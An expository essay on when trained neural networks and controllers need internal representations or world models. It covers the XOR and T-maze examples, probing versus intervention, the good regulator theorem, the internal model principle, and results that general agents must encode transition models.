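# When trained networks must build internal representations and when tracking the input is enough

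## Tracking an input and representing what lies behind it

An artificial neural network is a set of simple computing units joined by weighted connections. Each unit adds up the signals that reach it and passes on a value that depends on the sum. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to the ones its designers want, but it does not determine how the network produces them. In input tracking, the output depends only on the current input, and nothing inside the network stands for facts that input does not show. Alternatively, the network may carry an internal state, a pattern of values through which past inputs still affect the output. That state may stand for something the current input does not show, such as a cue that has vanished or the way a machine responds to its levers. A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that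 the system uses because it carries that information, though philosophers dispute the exact criteria, which a later section discusses.

The difference matters most when conditions change. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) observe that the crucial question is often whether good performance on a test has any chance of generalizing beyond it. A network that only tracks its input will fail wherever the input no longer indicates the answer.

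### Recoding the present input

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, began with the simplest networks, whose input units connect directly to their output units. They wrote that such networks have no internal representation and that "the coding provided by the external world must suffice." These networks give similar outputs to similar inputs, where similarity means overlap between the input patterns. That helps them generalise, but it also rules out tasks in which similar inputs need different outputs.

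The classic case is exclusive-or, where the output should be 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. If the output unit comes on when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ exceeds a threshold *θ*, no choice of weights gives the right output for all four input pairs. The input 00 must leave the unit off, so *θ* is at least 0. The inputs 10 and 01 must each turn it on, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ are both greater than *θ*. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than 2*θ*, which is at least *θ*, so the unit also comes on for 11, when it should stay off.

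Adding one hidden unit between the input and output solves the problem. In the solution that Rumelhart and colleagues drew, each input connects to both the hidden unit and the output unit with weight 1. The hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5, the output unit has a threshold of 0.5, and the connection from the hidden unit to the output unit has weight −2.

| Inputs | Sum at hidden unit | Hidden unit | Sum at output unit | Output |
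|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | off | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | off | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | off | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | on | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Networks can learn such solutions through training alone. After 558 passes through the four patterns, one network learned a mirror image of this design, with a hidden unit that comes on when neither input is on.

Rumelhart and colleagues called the pattern on the hidden units an internal representation, but in the sense used here it is still input tracking. In their account of the example, the output unit receives the hidden unit's signal as one more input, and a network with no hidden units could do the task if it were given a third input that was 1 whenever the first two were both 1. The hidden unit's value therefore depends only on the current pair of inputs. Recodings can be much more elaborate. In a network trained to tell whether four inputs contained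 an odd number of ones, the number of hidden units switched on equalled the number of zeros in the input. The network learned this count in training, but the count still depends only on the current input.

A different kind of task, near the end of the same chapter, uses a recurrent network, whose units feed their values back into the network at the next time step. The network receives two letters, one after the other, and then its inputs go blank for four steps while it must produce four digits. The first letter determines the first two digits and the second letter determines the rest, so A followed by B calls for 1, 2, 2, 3. Because the blank input is the same whatever the letters were, the network can only produce the right digits from something it has kept. After training on 20 of the 25 letter pairs, the network completed four of the other five correctly, and a second run from different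 starting weights got all five. The chapter notes that the hidden units might only be acting as "delay lines" that hold a signal for a fixed time. In a further test, the letters arrived at varying times, which fixed delays cannot handle. A larger network learned this version too, though more slowly and with a few more errors.

### The light and the corridor

In a smaller example, an agent sees a light on its left or its right. The light indicates the correct turn with 90% reliability. The agent then walks down a corridor that looks the same in both cases, reaches a junction and makes its only turn.

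If the light is still visible at the junction, the rule "turn toward the light" is right nine times in ten. No agent can do better on the strength of that light, and this one has kept nothing. If the light is out of sight by then, the view at the junction is identical in both cases. An agent that acts on the current view alone must act alike in both, so the light cannot help it. To benefit, it has to arrive with something inside it that differs according to which light it saw. (How much success the forgetful agent gives up is a calculation for the section on hidden facts and memory.)

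Psychologists call problems of this kind delayed response tasks. Machine-learning researchers usually call this one the T-maze, and *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) credits it to a 2001 paper by Bakker. The version in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chains several corridors together and makes the loss of the cue explicit. At each step, the agent receives two numbers for the cue and one for its own position. The cue is (1, 0) for left or (0, 1) for right at the corridor's start, and (0, 0) from then on.

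The condition that the corridor looks the same in both cases is important. Ziemke and Thieme (2002), in *Neuromodulation of Reactive Sensorimotor Mappings as a Short-Term Memory Mechanism*, evolved controllers for a simulated robot that passed a light on one side and then had to turn to that side at a junction. In this simplest maze, the controller never used the memory mechanism they had given it. It followed the left wall round to the goal when the light had been on the left, and otherwise drove on until the far wall triggered a right turn. Since the controller stored nothing, the two cases must have differed in the robot's position and heading, which its sensors could detect.

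An agent can also avoid the need for memory by keeping the cue in view. In a task from *Explain My Surprise* (2022), an agent in a room full of acid had to act on a cue given by a column. The task was meant to require memory, but an agent without memory learned to keep the column always in sight, even when the designers filled the room with walls that blocked the view from many angles. So whether a task requires memory depends partly on what the agent can do, and a designer's belief that a task requires memory is weak evidence that it does.

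Where the corridor is uninformative, trained networks do retain the cue. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) trained recurrent networks to copy an expert in such a maze and measured how many bits of information about the cue each one carried. A cue with two possible values is worth one bit. The successful networks carried between 1.00 and 1.50 bits along the corridor and none after the junction; with a two-bit cue, they carried exactly 2.00. The lower limit is expected, because the study counted networks as successful only if they retained the cue throughout the corridor. It is more informative that most of them retained no more than the task required and that all of them dropped the cue after the turn.

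### History, policy and hidden state

The history is the whole sequence of observations and actions so far, which in the example is light on the left, step forward, bare corridor, step forward, and so on up to the present view. A policy maps the history, and the goal if the agent has one, to an action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes this as *a*ₜ ~ *π*(· | *h*ₜ, *g*), meaning that the agent draws its action at time *t* from probabilities that depend on the history *h*ₜ and the goal *g*. The agent doesn't have to remember the whole history, because a policy that uses only the latest observation also fits this form.

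*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) defines memory as a function *M* of the history *h*, and the policy may depend on the history only through *M*(*h*). Input tracking is the special case in which *M*(*h*) is the latest observation. At the dark junction, two different histories end in the same observation. To benefit from the light, an agent needs an *M* that gives these histories different values. Giving them the same value is called aliasing.

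Under partial observability, the current observation does not settle the state of the world. An agent in this condition needs memory when histories that end in the same observation call for different actions, but not in every case. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) comes close to saying that memory is always needed, on the grounds that the true state is generally hidden and competent behaviour therefore "cannot rely on raw observations alone." The lit junction is a counterexample. The light is wrong one time in ten, so the correct turn stays hidden even while the light is in view, but the current observation supports as good a choice as the full history would. If both turns were equally likely to begin with, a light on the left makes the left turn 90% likely to be correct and the right turn 10% likely. Those probabilities,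 given the history, are the agent's belief state, and at the lit junction the agent can work them out from what it currently sees. As Zhu notes, past experience can also help an agent that sees the whole physical state, if it does not yet know how its environment behaves.

An internal state could hold two kinds of content. A state representation encodes how things are now, for example that the agent is halfway along the corridor and the light was on the left. A transition model encodes how the world changes, as the probability of each next state given the present state and an action. For example, a step forward leads to the next stretch of corridor, and a left turn leads to the goal if left is correct. A system could have either without the other. Researchers use "world model" for both, so they often misunderstand one another. Li and colleagues restrict their definition to state representations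 and leave the effects of actions for later work. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a transition model and explicitly excludes representations of the state alone. Here "world model" covers both.

### Recoverable, encoded, used

Claims that a network "has" a model run together three things that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the information can be recovered from behaviour. Richens and colleagues make a claim of this kind. Their algorithm gives an agent either-or goals, records which option it pursues, and estimates the environment's transition probabilities from those choices. It uses only the agent's behaviour, so it works even when the weights are private. They say the result doesn't show that the agent uses a model, for example to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. The corridor example shows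 that information can be recoverable from behaviour without being held in memory. If an agent turns toward the light, an observer can tell from the turn which light it saw, even at the lit junction, where the agent has stored nothing.

A stronger claim is that an internal state encodes the information. The usual evidence comes from a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen fact from a network's activations, the values of its units. If a probe can identify which light the agent saw when the agent is halfway down the dark corridor, the activations contain that information. Li and colleagues use this method to define a world model. By their definition, a network's internal state contains one if some simple function, typically a linear one, maps that state onto a simplified picture of the world. Good performance does not guarantee such a model. A program could predict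 every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and Li and colleagues see little point in saying that it has a model of the game.

They also discount cases in which an equally simple function could read the same picture straight from the input. For instance, counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of geography, so finding such a map inside a language model may reveal more about text than about the model. By the same check, a probe at the lit junction is worthless. In the dark corridor, the result depends on what counts as the input. The current view contains no sign of the light, but a network that receives the whole history at once still has the light in its input.

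The strongest claim is that the system uses the state as a model. Testing this requires an intervention, in which researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes as it should if the state has the supposed content. Li and colleagues cite a network that Radford and others trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether the review was favourable. When the researchers fixed that unit at one value, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at another, it wrote positive text. In the corridor, the test would be to take the internal state from a run with the light on the left and put it into a run with the light on the right. The agent should walk on normally and then turn the other way. If it just walks into a wall, researchers have learned only that the intervention can damage the network.

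Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress that last point in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Changing a component and seeing an effect shows that the component matters, but not what it does. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts song at once, but birds with permanent damage there recover. The results differ because sudden silencing also disturbs circuits downstream. In networks, later parts can also compensate for a part that researchers have removed.

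In practice, a network can encode information without using it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers, networks in which each position in a sequence can draw on earlier positions through links called attention, to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could recover each position's nesting depth from the activations. Erasing that information did not hurt performance on the harder versions of the task, whereas blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points. Blocking a random link cut it by about one point. The networks may still use the depth information, however, because further interventions suggested that the erased directions help to set up the link between partner brackets. The erasure test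 may therefore have measured their effect in the wrong place.

Probes can also mislead about where a network uses information. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a transformer inferred how expert its conversation partner was. A probe read this estimate best at layer 8, but changing it there had no effect on the output. Changes began to affect the output near layer 36, in layers where a probe could read little. A probe's failure to find a fact is therefore poor evidence that the network doesn't use it.

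Classical results show that an optimal controller can use belief states or a transition model but, as Nayebi stresses, not that it must. One tradition, going back to Conant and Ashby in 1970, holds that any good controller has to be a model of what it controls. A more recent view limits this requirement to agents that succeed at many different goals. Both views conflict with the position, made famous by the roboticist Rodney Brooks in 1991, that the world is its own best model and an agent can do well by responding to what it senses.

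## The view that a good controller must model what it controls

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that a good regulator must model the system it regulates. People who design regulators, for air traffic or for a chemical plant, often begin by building such a model, but until 1970 they regarded this as one method among several. Conant and Ashby wrote that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be "isomorphic with the system being regulated", meaning that the two match part for part. They also concluded that the brain, as the regulator of its owner's survival, must model its environment.

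*Business World Model* (2026), a paper on AI agents, still cites the 1970 title as a neat summary of the roots of world models in control theory. The theorem itself is a short result about probability and supports much less than the slogan suggests.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

The system is in some state *S*, the regulator takes an action *R*, and together they determine an outcome *Z* = *ψ*(*R*, *S*). In one of Conant and Ashby's examples, a hunter fires at a passing pheasant. *S* covers the bird and the gun, *R* covers what goes on in the hunter's brain, and *Z* is a hit or a miss. Each state of the system has a fixed probability, and a regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

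Regulation ordinarily means keeping the outcome within some set of good outcomes. Conant and Ashby considered this definition, but their proof uses a different one, in which a regulator succeeds if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Entropy, *H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*), measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero when the same outcome always occurs. It works even for outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl. But it doesn't depend on whether anyone wants the outcome. As Thobani (2024) points out in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, a regulator could minimise entropy by forcing the same bad outcome every time. An airport where every plane crashed would score as well as one where every plane landed.

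The proof is easiest to follow with a small table. Suppose the system has three equally likely states and the regulator has three actions, with these outcomes:

| | State *s*₁ | State *s*₂ | State *s*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action *r*₁ | *z*₁ | *z*₁ | *z*₁ |
| Action *r*₂ | *z*₂ | *z*₃ | *z*₂ |
| Action *r*₃ | *z*₂ | *z*₃ | *z*₃ |

Suppose a regulator takes *r*₁ in the first two states but tosses a coin between *r*₁ and *r*₂ in *s*₃. Outcome *z*₁ then occurs five times in six and *z*₂ once in six, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. The entropy would be 0.92 bits if the regulator always took *r*₂ in *s*₃, and zero if it always took *r*₁ there, so the coin toss does worse than the better of the two fixed choices.

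This holds in general. With the regulator's behaviour in the other states fixed, let *q* be the probability that it takes *r*₁ in *s*₃. If the two actions lead to different outcomes, the graph of entropy against *q* is an arch, so its lowest point is at *q* = 0 or *q* = 1. Conant and Ashby reached the same conclusion by showing that shifting a little probability from the less likely outcome to the more likely one always lowers the entropy. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes actions that would lead to different outcomes in the same state.

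The regulator might still mix actions that lead to the same outcome. If a fourth action had exactly the effects of *r*₁, a regulator could choose between the two at random without changing the outcome. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator unnecessarily complex, and they simplify it by always using the same one of the equivalent actions. The simplified regulator takes exactly one action in each state, so *R* = *h*(*S*) for some function *h*. The theorem proves only this, and a "model" here is a regulator whose actions are a function of the system's state.

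Conant and Ashby accepted that some equally successful regulators are not models in this sense, but only because they contain needless randomness. Thobani doubts that removing randomness always makes a regulator simpler, since a device without noise may be harder to build than one with it.

In the table, *z*₁ is the only outcome available in all three states, so the only regulator with zero entropy is the one that always takes *r*₁. Its action is a function of the state, though a constant one, so it counts as a model of the system. Yet it needs no sensors, and an observer would learn nothing about the system by watching it. Thobani gives a golfing version, in which the ground slopes so that every putt ends in the hole. A regulator that always holds the putter at 63 degrees is then optimal, and by the 1970 definition it is a model of where the hole is.

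A function can send many states to one action, so the theorem doesn't establish the part-for-part match that Conant and Ashby announced. When they looked for a definition of "model", they considered examples ranging from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to a subway map that gets only the connections right, and found no natural boundary in that range. They themselves warned that one could seemingly make almost any assertion true by adjusting the definitions.

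### Acting as if from a model

When different states call for different actions, an optimal regulator must act differently in them. Wentworth (2021) argues in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that even this does not show that the regulator works out the state. He calls the 1970 paper's title and summary perhaps "the most misleading" he has seen on a mathematics paper.

His first complaint is that Conant and Ashby's proof effectively gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state. They describe a regulator that receives information about disturbances, but in the proof it chooses its action directly from *S*. Such a regulator doesn't have to reconstruct the state, and it would count as a model even if it only copied the state to its output.

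That gap is fairly easy to close. Suppose the regulator sees only an observation *X*. If *X* determines *S*, the original proof still holds, and the regulator's action depends on *X* only through *S*. If *X* leaves *S* uncertain, Wentworth replaces minimum entropy with maximum expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the outcomes. The simplest optimal action then depends on *X* only through the regulator's belief state, *P*(*S* | *X*). Harwood (2025) proved the corresponding result for entropy in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*.

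Wentworth's other complaint survives these repairs. The theorems show that the best regulator is equivalent to one that first works out the state, or its probabilities, and then acts on the answer. Being equivalent to such a system is different from being one. At the lit junction of the corridor example, one agent might calculate that left is 90% likely to be correct and then turn left, while another simply turns toward the light. The two behave identically in every case, and a theorem that mentions only inputs and outputs cannot separate them. Harwood accepts this, and describes all these results, including his own, as behavioural rather than structural. (Wentworth then proves a theorem for regulators that must store information between two stages, which belongs with the later section on memory.)

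A commenter on Harwood's post raised a more basic doubt, that an ordinary room thermostat holds the temperature its user sets "without modelling or learning anything." Harwood replied that the theorem is a toy model and was never meant for building better thermostats. Engineers who study such devices have a more exact result.

### The internal model principle

Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, proved that a controller for a linear system needs two things to keep working when the system's parameters change slightly: feedback from the quantity it regulates and, inside the feedback loop, a model of the process that generates the disturbances or moving targets it has to deal with. Control theorists call that outside process the exosystem and the system under control the plant. Francis and Wonham published a further paper on the principle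 in 1976.

Suppose a machine shakes in a pattern that repeats every four time steps. The disturbing push *d* takes the values 3, 1, −3, −1 in turn, so *d*ₜ₊₂ = −*d*ₜ. The controller applies a force *u* and senses only the remaining error, *e*ₜ = *d*ₜ + *u*ₜ.

The simplest controller pushes back in proportion to the current error, with *u*ₜ = −*k* *e*ₜ. This is input tracking, and it gives *e*ₜ = *d*ₜ/(1 + *k*). With *k* = 9, a tenth of the shaking remains. A larger *k* reduces it further but never to zero. Wonham (2018) explains in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* that error feedback by itself can reduce the final error, but only with a very strong response.

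There is a simple reason why this controller can never finish the job. If the error were zero, the controller's input would be zero and it would apply no force, but the machine would still be shaking. To cancel the push exactly, a controller has to go on producing −3, −1, 3, 1 while its input is zero, and so it has to generate the pattern itself. One rule that achieves this is

*u*ₜ₊₂ = −*u*ₜ + ½*e*ₜ.

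Substituting it into the definition of the error gives *e*ₜ₊₂ = −½*e*ₜ. The error halves in size every two steps, however strong the shaking is and wherever in its cycle it starts. Once the error has gone, the controller follows *u*ₜ₊₂ = −*u*ₜ, the same rule as the disturbance. This shared rule is the internal model. It is a transition model of the shaking, without actions because the controller cannot affect the source. The controller's last two forces represent the shaking's state, which is how strong it is and where it is in its cycle.

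The model is even simpler for a constant disturbance, because the only rule is that the disturbance stays the same. The controller needs an integrator, a running total of past errors that stops changing when the error reaches zero. Wonham gives the integrator in PID control, a standard engineering design, as a familiar example.

Conant and Ashby called control by error primitive. They observed that a cow's blood has to cool before an error-driven reflex can warm it, so some variation always remains. The controller in the shaking machine also makes errors at first, but because the disturbance is predictable, those errors are enough to set up an oscillation that then cancels the disturbance without further correction.

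Wonham's 2018 version of the principle uses only sets and functions, so it does not require the system to be linear. It rests on four assumptions:

- From any starting point, the whole system settles into a pattern that the exosystem determines.
- The error then stays at exactly zero.
- The outside world affects the controller only through the error, so the controller runs on its own while the error is zero.
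- The sequence of controller states is enough to identify the state of the exosystem.

The controller's dynamics therefore copy those of the exosystem, with a different controller state for each exosystem state. This excludes the constant regulator that the 1970 definition allowed, unless the exosystem is constant too. Wonham also argues that the third assumption follows from the others if regulation stays perfect under a rich enough range of changes to the system's parameters.

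These conditions are demanding. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that many ordinary controllers violate the third condition. When there is noise and the target allows some margin, a controller must keep reacting to stay within that margin, so it never runs on its own. They also find it hard to justify a further requirement in earlier versions of the theorem, that once the system has settled, each state of the environment corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system. The more general version has also not fully replaced the original. In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) notes that the classical guarantees hold for linear systems, and that nonlinear systems need extra structural conditions for comparable guarantees.

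The demand for exactly zero error matters most for trained networks, which are rarely perfect. *Robust Data-Driven Nash Equilibrium Seeking under Partial-Decision Information* (2026) notes that if a designer gets some of the disturbance's frequencies wrong, the controller generally cancels the disturbance only approximately. Exact cancellation also requires a larger model as the disturbance becomes more complex, because the controller must copy every component of the exosystem's motion for each error it regulates, according to *Robust Decoupled Input Filtering for Internal Model Principle-Based Output Regulation* (2026). Even then, the principle guarantees only that the error eventually vanishes, and implies little about how the controller behaves in the meantime.

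So the principle requires an internal model in one kind of case, when a controller must completely cancel a disturbance that continues after the error signal has reached zero. If a tenth of the shaking is acceptable, the proportional rule, which stores nothing, is good enough.

### A bicycle spring and a rock

Psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists have nevertheless cited both theorems as proof that intelligent agents need internal models. Thobani argues that neither theorem proves this, because even the internal model principle's stricter definition of a model includes things nobody would call models.

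One of Thobani's examples is a bicycle with a suspension spring. The exosystem is the ground under the front wheel, and the spring is the controller. He stipulates that each change in the ground's height is half the previous one, until the changes are so small that the ground is level from then on. Regulation is perfect when the bicycle is level. The spring's length corresponds one-to-one to the ground's height, and the other conditions also hold, so by the definition the spring models the terrain. But the spring's length matches the ground only because the ground is pressing on it. Nothing uses the length to predict what comes next, and no one could take the spring off the bicycle and use it to simulate the road ahead.

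A defender could require that the exosystem have no effect on the controller while regulation is perfect. Thobani responds by imagining a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. The first wave throws the rock up the beach if the wave is high or drags it to the seabed if the wave is low, and later waves never move it. The rock also contains a natural clock, perhaps a regular pattern of radioactive emission. The rock's location and clock together are enough to work out how high the current wave is. The rock's states can therefore be sorted into those that coincide with high waves and those that coincide with low ones. This gives a perfect match between rock and sea, so the definition is satisfied again.

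The match comes from sorting the rock's states, using the waves to decide which ones belong together. Thobani argues that nobody could read the waves off the rock without an independent way to sort its states, and a list of which states belong together would be infinitely long. The example is a little too simple to support this argument, since the waves only alternate, and anyone who could number the clock's states could sort them by checking whether each number was odd or even. His other argument, which does not depend on this one, is that the match explains no success because nothing in the rock uses it.

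Thobani therefore suggests that the variables in a real internal model must predict variables in the target system, and that an agent must be able to use those predictions to guide its actions. The model may also need to run offline, without constant input from the target system, although he thinks a limited ability to do so might be enough.

The examples work against the definition, their target, but are weaker against the reasoning in the shaking-machine case, because neither the spring nor the rock achieves anything by regulating. The bicycle comes level when the road does, with or without a spring. The oscillating controller arguably meets Thobani's own standard, since its stored forces predict the next push, it acts on them, and it would carry on for a while if someone cut the error signal. Particular controllers may still contain genuine models, but his objection removes the general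 proof that good control requires one.

### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Some recent work tries to preserve the general claim by changing what "model" means. Ruffini measures regulation by how much shorter the shortest program that could produce the system's output is with the regulator on than with it off. Suppose the difference is Δ bits, and the regulator and the world share *M* bits of information. If shorter programs are more probable in advance, then the probability of any particular pairing of world and regulator, given the output, is at most a constant times 2^(*M* − Δ). This limit halves with each bit by which *M* falls short of Δ. The result doesn't require linearity or perfect regulation. But sharing information means only that a description of the regulator would shorten a description of the world. Something can share information in this sense without predicting anything,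 as a key does with its lock.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) go further in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proving a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator, under a very undemanding definition of regulation. An agent and its environment each have a state, and some combinations of the two count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of good combinations that the pair never leaves once inside. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment. Under this interpretation, the agent updates its beliefs consistently as it acts and senses, and those beliefs imply that its goal is always met.

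Suppose a thermostat must keep the temperature between 19 and 21 degrees, and the temperature rises by one degree per step with the heater on and falls by one with it off. The thermostat switches the heater off at 21, switches it on at 19, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Starting at 19 with the heater on, the heater setting and temperature cycle indefinitely through four combinations: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. An observer can therefore list the temperatures that go with each setting, which are 19 and 20 for "on" and 20 and 21 for "off". These lists are the beliefs that the theorem attributes to the thermostat.

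The attributed beliefs also update as beliefs should. When the heater is on, the attributed belief is that the room is at 19 or 20, so after one more step of heating it must be at 20 or 21. If the sensor then shows 21, the thermostat switches off, and the belief that goes with "off" includes 21. If the sensor shows anything else, the room must be at 20, the heater stays on, and the belief that goes with "on" includes 20. That belief also includes 19, which the evidence has ruled out. Virgo and colleagues allow this because they let the agent forget, but a belief must never exclude a temperature that is still possible given the evidence.

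The commenter's thermostat therefore has a model in this sense, but no one has found anything new inside it. The belief sets are the four combinations, sorted by heater setting, and Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that their belief map is the set of safe combinations "in disguise". They hold that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system. The observer decides where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the goal is, and which set of safe combinations to use. Another observer could attribute different beliefs to the same device, but the system's real dynamics determine which interpretations are consistent. Baltieri and colleagues make a similar point about the internal model principle, where the "model" is a map that a theorist draws between two systems from outside.

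The theorem applies to everything, including a doorstop, which keeps a door open and has only one state. It attributes to the doorstop a single, unchanging belief that the world is in one of the acceptable states. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and see little reason to take it seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, who rules out suspects as clues come in and whose attributed beliefs would change accordingly. Conant and Ashby had told designers to start by building a model, but Virgo and colleagues do not, because a designer who needs a doorstop can simply make one. They expect most systems of interest to fall between the doorstop and the detective, but they do not yet have a way to measure where a given system falls.

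## The view that agents with many goals must know how the world works

A system with only one job can do it without any information about the world, as a doorstop does. The regulators in the 1970 theorem also had a single fixed aim, which is why one that always took the same action could count as a model. This changes if an agent must succeed at many different goals in the same world. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent, if it is sufficiently capable, are enough to reveal the world's transition probabilities. They do not accept a fixed rule for choosing actions as meaningful evidence of a model.

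Richens, Abel and colleagues argue against the "model-free" approach to AI, which trains agents to act well without building an explicit model that predicts what their actions will do. Their poster on the same result, *General agents need world models*, shortens the conclusion to "Agents = World models" and adds that no model-free path leads to general AI. Here "world model" always means a transition model.

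### What the theorem assumes

The world has a finite number of states. At each step the agent chooses from at least two actions, and *P*ₛₛ′(*a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. These probabilities never change, and the agent always sees which state it is in. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions, which excludes worlds with irreversible mistakes, such as a robot falling into a pit it can't leave.

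The simplest goals specify a set of acceptable states or actions, one of which the agent must reach now, at the next step or eventually. These goals can be chained into a sequence that the agent must complete in order, and the number of goals in the sequence is its depth. Goals can also be joined by "or". Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The better choice depends on how likely each repair step is to work and how easy engineers are to find.

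For every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − *δ*) times the best achievable chance. If the best possible robot would succeed half the time and *δ* is 0.1, a robot that meets this condition succeeds at least 45% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random, but it assumes nothing about how the agent was trained or what its parts are.

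Under these conditions, the agent's policy determines an estimate *P̂* of each transition probability *P*, with an error of at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

For a transition with probability 0.3 and an agent with *δ* = 0.1, the limit is about 0.10 at depth 51 and 0.03 at depth 501. An agent with *δ* = 0.9 may achieve only a tenth of the best success rate, but long goals can make up for this poor performance, and at depth 501 the limit is still about 0.09.

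The limit is less informative for rare events. If *P* is 0.001, the limit at depth 501 with *δ* = 0.1 is about 0.002, twice the probability, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and stay within the limit. At depth 1 the formula gives no limit, and Richens and colleagues prove separately that agents concerned only with the next step need no transition model. The next section covers that result.

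They conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. They also think the result could help safety work, because people could extract the model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans.

### Reading a probability from a choice

The proof gives a procedure for extracting the probabilities. Suppose a robot can pull a lever that releases a ball 30% of the time, and an observer wants to learn that figure from the robot's behaviour. The observer gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways: press the red button and then get at most *k* balls from ten pulls, or press the green button and then get more than *k*.

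The first press commits the robot to one option. After that, no skill can improve its chances, because it just has to keep returning to the lever and pulling it. It can always get back eventually, and there is no time limit. Its chance of success therefore depends only on *k* and on how often the lever works:

| *k* | Red: at most *k* balls | Green: more than *k* balls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
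| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The best robot presses green when *k* is 0, 1 or 2 and red from 3 upwards. Dividing the switching point by the number of pulls gives an estimate of 3/10 for the lever's probability. A switch between 2 and 3 means the probability is between about 0.26 and 0.36. With a hundred pulls, the switch would come between 29 and 30, and the range would shrink to about 0.296 to 0.306.

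An imperfect robot may sometimes pick the worse option, but only if its chance of success is close enough to that of the better one. At *k* = 2, red is 62% as likely to succeed as green, and at *k* = 3, green is 54% as likely to succeed as red. A robot with *δ* = 0.1 isn't allowed either mistake, so it must still switch at 3. A robot with *δ* = 0.5 is allowed both, so it might switch at 2, 3 or 4.

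Each pull adds two links to the goal, one for reaching and pulling the lever and one for the result. The first button press adds one more, so ten pulls make a goal of depth 21. The observer repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state, and needs to know only which button the robot would press first. The theorem is stated for agents that are competent at every goal up to a given depth, but the proof uses only a small family of goals like these.

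### A test on imperfect agents

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions.

The experiment used a simpler either-or goal, in which the robot chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. With the lever, the choice might be between getting one ball from one pull and getting no balls from *k* pulls. The first has a chance of 0.3. The second has a chance of 0.343 when *k* is 3 and 0.240 when *k* is 4, so the best robot switches from no balls to one ball when *k* reaches 4. That switch shows that the lever's probability of giving a ball is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

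With the longest goals, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.155 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.031 for those with 10,000. For the most experienced agents, raising the maximum depth from 10 to 50 cut the error from 0.066 to 0.034, but raising it to 600 gained almost nothing more. For the least experienced, raising it from 10 to 600 only cut the error from 0.171 to 0.155. The remaining error presumably came mostly from gaps in what the agents had learned, which no choice of goals could remove.

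Richens and colleagues also estimated the greatest goal depth at which each agent's average regret stayed within 0.04. The error fell roughly as one over the square root of that depth, so agents that could handle goals four times as deep had about half the error. Good average performance was enough to produce this pattern in this small world, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which makes *δ* = 1, and at that value the theorem places no useful limit on the error.

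However, the researchers designed these agents to be model-based. Each one built a transition model from its experience and used it to calculate which option to choose. The extraction algorithm had no access to that model, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model from choices alone, even when the agent is imperfect. It doesn't test whether an agent that wasn't designed to use a model would acquire one through training.

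### Changing the world instead of the goal

An earlier theorem, from Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), kept the goal fixed and varied the world. The agent makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, which affects its score but not the world. The world is a set of variables that influence one another. A causal model of it specifies which variables directly influence which, and how probable each value of a variable is given its direct causes.

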